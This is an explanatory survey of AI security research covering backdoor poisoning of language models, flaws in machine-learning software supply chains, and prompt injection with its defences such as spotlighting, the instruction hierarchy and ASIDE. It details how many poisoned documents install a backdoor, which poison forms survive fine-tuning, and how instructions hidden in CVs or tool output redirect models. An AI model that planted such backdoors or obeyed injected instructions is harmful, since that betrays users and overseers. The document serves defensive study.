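Whether an attacker can compromise a model for $60 depends on how much poisoned data the attack requires. Earlier studies usually expressed this amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, and more for larger models trained on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more data, as they do in practice. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the data to teach the model to produce gibberish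 after a trigger.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

A plausible reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't show the model the trigger followed by normal text, which would directly contradict the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, and larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

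The researchers found the same pattern with a harmful behaviour when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests but comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed.

By this standard, public sources are highly vulnerable. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that timed edits could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

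### How far the result extends

*SilentCall* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning test with a different behaviour, a hidden call to an outside tool, in 161 training runs of one model with about 4 billion parameters. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training set. But the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 examples, even when these made up 49% of the training set, and it became common only from about 1,000. Near that threshold, success depended on chance in training. The "near-constant" number of examples needed is therefore constant across dataset sizes but varies with the behaviour.

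The pretraining experiments also used about the simplest backdoor possible, one that makes the model produce gibberish. This behaviour is easy to learn and gives an attacker little beyond nuisance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that success with 250 documents doesn't prove that 250 could make a frontier model steal data, since that behaviour is more complex and the model is much larger.

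Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested a harmful behaviour: a backdoor that made an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them as agents that run commands on a user's computer. Roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the pretraining data, were poisoned.

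The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a type of file path that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when it was a rare string inserted into material the agent reads. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests, so normal testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

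When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable. Nobody has yet reported how the stronger trigger performs with so few documents. So far, researchers have shown that a few hundred documents can plant backdoors for simple behaviours, but the experiments that produced a reliable harmful action from pretraining data used hundreds of thousands.

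Clean data do dilute poison meant to make a model worse at everything, because every clean document teaches the same general skill that the poison impairs. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how corrupted data affect a model's predictions on clean text. They found that the loss of quality was roughly C·εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share of the data (not the perturbation budget) and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. If a were 1.5, halving the corrupted share would cut the damage by a factor of 2.8.

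### When backdoors survive further training

Poison in a pretrained model is useful to an attacker only if it survives what developers do next. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, but they did not test realistic fine-tuning.

Clean fine-tuning data rarely contain the trigger, so fine-tuning does little to remove a backdoor directly. But the backdoor shares its weights with everything else the model does, and changing those weights for other purposes can destroy it, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning changes a network's later layers more than its first ones, so a backdoor in the first layers is more likely to survive.

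In early experiments, backdoors survived clean fine-tuning at very different rates. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), clean fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate from 97% to 6%, 13% or 37%, depending on which public text collection the researchers used. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning on 20,000 customer reviews reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99.6% to between 59% and 65%.

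Attackers can make a backdoor more likely to survive later fine-tuning by planning for it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a method that chooses the trigger so that ordinary training and the backdoor push the weights in similar directions. These backdoors kept 99–100% of their effect through fine-tuning on other tasks. Updating the entire model without data from the original task reduced success to 67%, but also made the model worse at that task. Freezing some of the weights preserved the backdoor completely.

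Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way for companies to save money on fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) identifies it as a poor way to overwrite a backdoor in pretrained weights. The methods that best preserve a pretrained model's useful behavior also tend to preserve its unwanted behavior.

The kind of fine-tuning may matter less than its extent. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) recounts that in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor that inserted vulnerabilities into code, and that it stayed active through reinforcement learning meant to make the models safe. Unlike that backdoor, Hu and colleagues' came from pretraining data, and a full sequence of clean training left it almost unchanged. With the natural trigger,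 the largest agent's rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

The form of the poisoned text mattered more. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact produced the 92.7% result, while simulated conversations that demonstrated the link produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on clean conversations easily overwrites a learned pattern of response but does not correct a false belief.

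It is less clear whether larger models retain poison better. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, final success with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as model size increased. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for poison that made models favour one company over a rival. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the bias in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. This bias has no trigger and can influence any answer about the two companies, so fine-tuning has more opportunity to change it than to change a rule that applies only when a certain string appears. That might explain the disagreement, but the models also differed in size and training, and no experiment has compared both kinds of poison in the same models.

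Developers can also try to remove backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method that installs a second, harmless backdoor to try to displace an unknown one, then removes the harmless one. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, and removing it eliminated almost all the rest. When the researchers had installed up to four original backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no simple way to confirm that the method has worked.

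### Curation, hashes and private data

Web text passes through several filters before a model trains on it, and most of it doesn't survive. Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would. They examined 181,857 web pages and found that 3.4% had comment sections, where outsiders can often post. Of the comments on those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Only 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed filters for format, language and quality. Multiplied together, these rates give

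0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues estimate a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They simulated the posting on stored copies of pages, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, which would increase the number of attempts needed. Text in online advertisements had no realistic chance of getting into the training set, because the conversion to plain text doesn't capture it.

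Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used, but left intact about two-thirds of the false claims in another type of poison. The hardest poison to filter is therefore the kind that reads like ordinary prose, as did the most durable poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

The constant-number result makes filtering harder still. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, an attacker facing a filter that catches 90% of them has to get 2,500 as far as the filter, ten times as many. But to stop the attack outright, a developer has to catch nearly all of them.

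Hashes work better against the expired-domain attack. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, developers can discard any download that doesn't match. They also lose images that changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing them. A matching hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer hashed it, so it can't protect against poison that was already there, such as a malicious Wikipedia edit captured in a snapshot.

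Keeping data private protects only the stage of training that uses them. Fine-tuning data are usually private, which makes them harder to poison, but Hu and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning on clean data may not remove poison already in the pretrained model. A company could avoid inheriting poison by training from scratch on its own data, but few companies have enough text for a capable language model. Private data may be vulnerable too, because, as Souly and colleagues note, developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. How practical this would be is less well studied.

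## Flaws in shared machine-learning libraries and file formats

A company that trains its own model on its own data avoids the inherited flaws described above, but it probably runs that model on the same public software as its competitors. If the library that opens photographs has a coding error, an attacker who exploits it may gain control of the whole machine, and the model's weights hardly matter. This differs from an attack in which an adversarial photograph fools a classifier, where the code does what its programmers intended and the fault lies in the weights.

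The two kinds overlap a little, because software also affects training. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that the same adversarial attack behaved differently on models built with different frameworks, because the models had learned different features. Still, a programmer can usually fix a coding error without retraining a model.

### The common stack

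Most machine-learning products depend on several of the layers below.

| Layer | What it does | Examples | What an attacker might supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Opens and resizes images, splits text into tokens | OpenCV, Pillow | A malformed or specially altered file |
| Numerical framework | Does the arithmetic of training and running a model | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Inputs of a size the programmers didn't expect |
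| Model-file loader | Reads saved weights | PyTorch's loader, safetensors | A malicious model file |
| Inference server | Runs a model for many users at once | vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp | A network message |
| Package index | Distributes libraries | PyPI, the main index for Python | A malicious release |
| Model hub | Distributes trained models | Hugging Face | A malicious model |

Many companies use a gateway, which forwards requests to models from several suppliers and stores the secret keys for each account. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, is one of the most widely used.

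*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) was an early survey of the frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code, and Caffe depended on 137 other packages. The researchers found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks depended on, and 11 were in OpenCV, an image library also used by many programs without machine learning.

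Most of the flaws only let an attacker crash or hang a program. For example, a function in numpy, a library for numerical work, looped forever when given an empty list, so a crafted sound file could hang a sound classifier. Others were more serious. OpenCV's reader for BMP images took the number of colours from the file without checking that they would fit in the memory set aside for them. With a malformed image, Xiao and colleagues took remote control of a machine running one of Caffe's sample programs. They also found an error that could let an attacker overwrite the classifier's answer in memory, which has the same effect as an adversarial example but needs no search over pixels.

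### When resizing changes the picture

Xiao and colleagues noticed that machine-learning frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes read the same file differently, so a person who checks a picture may not see what the model receives. Most vision models accept images of one fixed size, so a library shrinks larger photographs to fit. This resizing can cause the same mismatch even when the code contains no error.

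Suppose a service shrinks an image from 2,240×2,240 pixels to 224×224, so that each pixel of the small image replaces a block of 100. The quickest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block. Plain bilinear scaling averages only the four pixels at the block's centre, so an attacker who knows the method and the two sizes can change only those four. If every pixel in a block has a brightness of 200 and the attacker sets the central four to 50, the small image gets a value of 50, whereas an average over the whole block would give 194. By doing this in every block, the attacker can make the small image show something else while the large one looks like the original with faint speckling.

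Xiao, Li and colleagues described this attack in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2019). Quiring, Klein and colleagues compared the scaling code of three libraries in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020). OpenCV and TensorFlow were vulnerable with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, but resisted the attack when set to average over the whole area. Pillow also resisted it with bilinear and bicubic scaling, because it averages over a wider area the more it shrinks an image, but its nearest-neighbour scaling was as vulnerable as that of the other two libraries. TensorFlow has since added an anti-aliasing option that widens the area in a similar way, but developers have to turn it on.

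The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, or even to know which model the service uses. Every model whose images are scaled by the same method to the same size receives the same false picture, so this attack depends less on the target model than the transfer attacks described earlier. In 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits used scaling to hide written instructions in images sent to several products based on Google's Gemini. But a developer can remove most of the weakness by changing one setting. The change requires some extra computation, and it may slightly reduce accuracy if the model was trained on images shrunk by a different method.

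### Model files that can run code

Opening some model files can run code by design, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a coding error, as they would with a photograph.

Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects, and PyTorch has long used it for trained models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Some instructions create a number or a list, and others call a function named in the file. Legitimate files use these calls to rebuild objects that Python can't recreate by copying values, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file is loading, with all the permissions of the person or server that loaded it, so testing the model's answers afterwards can't prevent the attack.

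Attackers can distribute malware through model hubs. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported that Hugging Face's scanner had missed two malicious models on the hub, both packed in an unusual compression format.

Developers have two main remedies. The first is PyTorch's weights-only loading, which still reads pickle files but allows only a few simple types of content. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*, these are dictionaries, lists and tensors (the grids of numbers that hold the weights). This method is safe only if the restriction has no gaps. The second is Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, whose files contain no instructions. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor, and the rest is plain numbers.

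OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes how, in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with weights-only loading turned on. PyTorch's documentation had described this setting as safe, according to the advisory text in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, which credits the discovery to Ji'an Zhou, so the flaw exposed people who had followed the advice. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw in January 2025, and the advisory followed on 18 April, so developers who had updated promptly were safe before most attackers could have heard of the problem.

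The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, on the assumption that no user has to do anything. That assumption fits a service that loads customers' models automatically better than it fits a researcher who has to be persuaded to download one. Docker's page also lists an estimated chance of only about 0.2% that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. A severity score measures the harm a successful attack could do, and is a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

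Safetensors doesn't remove every risk either. Code that reads a header can contain errors, as OpenCV's BMP reader did. The format also stores only numbers, so the program that uses them must be supplied separately, and some models on public hubs come with their own Python code for users to run. A safe file format also has no effect on a backdoor that the model has learned, because the backdoor is in the numbers.

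### One unsafe pattern, copied between servers

Pickle causes similar trouble when programs use it for messages. Inference servers often split a large model across several processes or machines, which then have to exchange data. Several servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version includes a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. If a server uses this function on a connection that accepts messages from anyone, an outsider who can reach the server can run commands on it.

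Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting such attacks, found this pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then looked for it elsewhere. It named the pattern ShadowMQ. The table lists the affected projects and their status when Oligo published its findings in November 2025.

| Software | CVE number | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
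| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: replaced pickle with another data-only format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | None |

The projects had the same flaw because their programmers had copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang opened with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both. ZeroMQ and pickle worked as designed. The flaw was in the copied code, so each project had to find and fix its own copy, which took longer than updating a shared library would have. Modular fixed its copy eight months after Meta made its repair.

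The number of systems this put at risk is uncertain. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but many kinds of programs use ZeroMQ, and Oligo could identify only some of the connections as belonging to working inference servers. The severity of the original flaw in Meta's software is also debatable, since The Hacker News (2025) lists two scores for it, 6.3 and 9.3.

### Attacks on inference servers in 2026

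A year later, an attacker exploited an SGLang flaw against NEAR AI, a company that runs models for customers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how the intruder ran code on one of its inference servers and moved on to other systems. The intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that NEAR AI has since patched every inference server. Its account does not connect the breach to ShadowMQ, so SGLang's incomplete repair may be unrelated.

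On 8 November the intruder could also have read requests as the server processed them, including those in NEAR AI's confidential mode. This mode uses confidential computing, in which special hardware hides data from the company that operates the machine. But requests have to be readable inside the protected area for the model to process them, and the intruder's code was running there. The hardware therefore gave no protection against a coding error.

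Later that month the security firm VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports a severity score of 9.8. An optional component that spreads a model over several machines skipped a safety check when it received an empty tensor, and then wrote data to the wrong part of memory. Only people who had turned on the component and let outsiders reach it were at risk. The maintainers released a fix on 24 November, two days before the disclosure. Programmers have made this kind of mistake for decades, and it resembles numpy's trouble with empty lists in 2017, though the consequences are much worse.

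### Malicious releases of popular packages

An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package doesn't need to find a coding error, because users install the attacker's code themselves. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a package for detecting objects in images. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that these versions installed a cryptocurrency miner on victims' computers.

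LiteLLM, a gateway, suffered two such attacks in 2026. Gateways are much better targets because they handle so many secret keys. In March, attackers obtained a token that let them publish LiteLLM releases on PyPI, and uploaded versions that stole passwords and keys. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user complained 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the versions after 2 hours 32 minutes. In that time, people and automated build systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

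The number is so high because many users install whichever version is newest. Users install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times in 152 minutes, so the malicious versions accounted for about 46% of installations. In most of the others, developers had "pinned" an older version, meaning they had specified exactly which one to install.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since one company's build system may fetch the same package hundreds of times. The number of corporate domains linked to the stolen data is a better measure. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 such domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations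 Worldwide* (2026), an automatically generated summary on the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000. Neither figure shows how many organisations suffered further harm.

LiteLLM then tightened its release process. It moved releases to a private repository, signed its software images, and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On 21 October an attacker still compromised a release, using login tokens stolen from three engineers. One account changed the release process, another approved the release, and the third deleted the records. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have helped a user. Reading that version's source code on GitHub would not have revealed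 the malware either.

This time the release stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and in the registries for Docker, a system for packaging software, for 2 hours 34 minutes. The malware had already sent out whatever it found before the release was removed, so victims had to replace every key on an affected machine as well as remove the package. Researchers at the security firm Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after the theft and checking whether they gave access to AI models.

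PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that rejects any version published within the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases in both March and October, because other people noticed the problem within hours. Cooldowns work only while enough other users install new versions immediately and report what they find. They also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI advises developers to combine them with a tool that lets security updates through.

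### Is the machine-learning stack worse?

These cases support the premise that an error in one shared component exposes many products. They give much less support to the claim that machine-learning systems are easier to attack than other software, because most of the cases had little to do with machine learning.

The March attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a general tool that scans software for security problems. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign through several other targets, including npm, the main index for JavaScript packages, and the security company Checkmarx. The attackers also compromised telnyx, a package for making telephone calls, whose malicious versions stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. An attack in May hit the official Python package of the AI company Mistral and more than 170 npm packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security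 Update* (2026). LiteLLM escaped that attack because its programmers had written their own connection to Mistral's service instead of using the package.

Flaws in the code itself are often ordinary too. In October the security company Check Point published two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that could let anyone with an account take it over. One was a missing permission check. An outside expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* calls them "familiar application security failures". LiteLLM had fixed both in version 1.83.9, probably months earlier, since it had reached version 1.91 by July.

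The strongest reason to think machine-learning software is less secure than average is that its developers habitually share model files that can run code. Other programmers also use pickle, a Python format that allows this, but machine-learning developers routinely download large files from strangers and load them on machines with valuable data and expensive processors. The habit comes more from custom than from technical need, since the Safetensors format stores model weights without executable code.

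The speed of development probably matters as well. LiteLLM went from version 1.83 at the end of March to version 1.106 by 21 October, a new series about every nine days. That leaves little time for review and gives users a reason to install the newest version without checking it. Oligo also blames the pace of development for the copying behind ShadowMQ. But these are a few projects chosen because something went wrong with them, and other young, popular software may change just as fast.

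Programmers find many flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. Xiao and colleagues found that fuzzing worked poorly on the code that runs a model. Almost every image passes through the same calculations, so a fuzzer can't detect that one image is closer than another to causing, say, a division by zero. Fuzzing still works on the code that opens files, which contained many of the flaws they found.

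A fair test would compare machine-learning libraries with other libraries of similar age, size and popularity, measuring how many flaws each has and how long repairs take. These cases can't replace that comparison. Attackers and researchers look hardest at currently popular software, so a long list of flaws in AI tools may partly reflect how many people were looking.

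## Language models read instructions and data in the same stream

An attacker's planted text can pass for an instruction because a language model reads instructions and data in the same stream. This attack, called prompt injection, has no faulty line of code to correct, unlike most flaws in shared libraries.

### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message. The program around the model builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the message. It joins them end to end and puts a marker before each part to show its role, such as "system" for the developer's instructions or "tool" for anything that a mail program or search engine returns. It then converts the whole text, markers included, into one sequence of tokens.

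The word "forward" becomes the same list of numbers, or embedding, whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, show how the two kinds of text then mix. At each position c, the model adds up information from the positions it has read so far:

h_c = Σ α_cj · v_j (trusted positions) + Σ α_cj · v_j (untrusted positions)

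Here v_j is the information from position j and α_cj is the weight the model gives it. In standard models these weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so the stranger's message always has some influence on the reply. Without that influence, the model couldn't summarise the message.

Role markers can change how much influence each part has, but only because providers train models to put system and user text ahead of tool output. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data strengthen this habit, because in recorded conversations the model almost always did what the system message asked. The markers don't block any instructions. Some attacks put forged markers in tool output to make it look more privileged. An application can strip these out, but the attacker can still write the instruction in ordinary words.

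### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a web page asks for a customer's name, and the program pastes the visitor's answer between quotation marks in a command that looks up that name. The database uses punctuation to tell commands from values, so a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL ends the name early, and the database runs the rest as a command.

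A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The program sends the name separately, and the database can only use it as a value, whatever characters it contains.

| Step | Database | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The program pastes typed text into a command | The program pastes retrieved text into a prompt |
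| Reading | Fixed grammar separates commands from values | The model predicts the next token from all the text |
| Attack | Typed punctuation ends the value early | Retrieved text contains a sentence phrased as an instruction |
| Repair | Send the value separately from the command | No equivalent inside the model |

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses the last row in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In his example, a recruitment system uses a model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements. One candidate's CV contains text, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to approve it for interview. The model reads this text along with everything else and may follow it. He argues that developers may never be able to rule this out as they can with SQL injection, because a model has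 no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises against using them where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The CV also shows why the boundary is hard even to define. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but the screening model's answer is supposed to depend on what the CV says. "Ten years' experience" should raise the score and a hidden instruction should not, but a sentence claiming that the candidate meets every requirement falls somewhere in between. Users sometimes want the model to follow instructions in the data, as when they ask an assistant to do what a colleague's email requests.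 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data as an open research question.

### Older systems that mixed commands with data

Telephone networks once carried control tones on the same line as the conversation, and callers made free long-distance calls by imitating the tones. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) recall that telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

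In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies data that spill into the wrong part of memory. Because computers keep programs and data in the same memory, the computer may run those data as code. Pant and colleagues count roughly three decades of work to contain the problem, including processors that block code from running in memory marked as data, and programming languages that prevent most such errors. SQL injection also took a long time to contain; David C writes that it is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites.

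Hand-written software had this flaw for decades. But in the earlier cases engineers could eventually enforce a separation between instructions and data in the component that had mixed them, whether the telephone line, the processor or the database. Researchers have tried to do the same for language models by marking untrusted text, training models to rank instructions, and changing how models represent data.

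### Marking untrusted text

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested several ways to make the origin of text more obvious to the model, an approach they call spotlighting. The simplest is to put special symbols before and after the untrusted document and tell the model not to obey anything between them. Datamarking instead inserts a symbol throughout the document, for example in place of every space. Encoding rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

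They tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to ignore the task and reply with a single keyword. Without protection, the attack succeeded between 50% and 60% of the time when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. Symbols at the beginning and end cut this by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language tests, but encoding badly reduced GPT-3.5's performance. GPT-4 performed well with encoding on most tests.

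An attacker who learns which symbols mark the end of a document can write them into the text, so that the document appears to end early. Hines and colleagues therefore suggest using a new random marker for every request. If the marker were five characters drawn from a set of 20, an attacker would have one chance in 3.2 million of guessing it.

These results come from 2023 models and one simple attack that wasn't designed to get around the defence. Hines and colleagues also admit that they don't know why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests, based on Google's tests, that the inserted symbols mainly break up the words of the attack, making the model less likely to recognise them as an instruction. If so, spotlighting works more by garbling the attack than by marking the text as untrusted. Spotlighting also roughly doubles the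 number of tokens in the untrusted part of the prompt.

### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. It compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine.

OpenAI's current version of the hierarchy ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a procedure that starts with every possible reply and goes through the roles from the top. At each role, it keeps only the replies that satisfy that role's instructions. If that would leave no replies, it ignores the instructions that conflict. Taken literally, this rule ranks instructions without separating them from data. An instruction in an email to add a link to the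 summary doesn't conflict with a request for a summary, so the model would add the link unless a higher-ranking message forbade following instructions in emails.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks with simple rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote messages to make it break the rules and revised them based on which ones worked, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. Training raised the share of conflicts between instructions that GPT-5-Mini handled correctly from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests. The share rose from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model. The trained model did about as well as before in science and mathematics, but its win rate in general chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

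Failures against human attackers fell by two-thirds, which is a large improvement. But nearly one attack in eight still worked, whereas a parameterised query has no such failure rate.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. But the chances vary by model and attacker, and more capable models weren't reliably more robust.

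### Giving data a different representation

Changing the model itself is closer to the telephone companies' remedy. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues gave every token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. To make the data embedding, they took the numbers in the usual embedding two at a time and rotated each pair by 90°, so that (a, b) became (−b, a). The application decides which text counts as data, so an attacker can't change the label by forging a marker.

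The researchers applied this to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, training them on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. They compared these with standard models that had only markers and a written explanation of which part was data. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. On the second set, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

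Zverev and colleagues also checked whether the network keeps instructions and data distinct internally. In the altered Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer, and better than in the other versions at later layers. Yet 41.3% of the attacks in the second set of tests succeeded against this model, compared with 43.3% for the standard version. Information about where text came from is therefore not enough, because nothing in the model's calculations forces it to act on that information.

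Pant and colleagues argue that no improvement of this kind can be perfect. If T is the total variation distance between the model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text (0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap), then even the best possible test of where a piece of text came from errs with probability

½ · (1 − T)

when both sources are equally common. At T = 0.98, it errs 1% of the time. For ordinary embeddings T must be below 1, because both kinds of text use the same words. For the deeper layers, which take context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it. Their theorem also rules out only a guarantee of perfection, so it is compatible with a failure rate low enough for many uses.

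### Limiting what the system may do

The other approach is to accept that an attacker may fool the model, and to limit the consequences with ordinary software. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

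In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Before reading the calendar, the assistant commits to a plan of reading today's entries and then emailing them to the boss's address. Instructions that an attacker has planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but they can still alter the email's contents.

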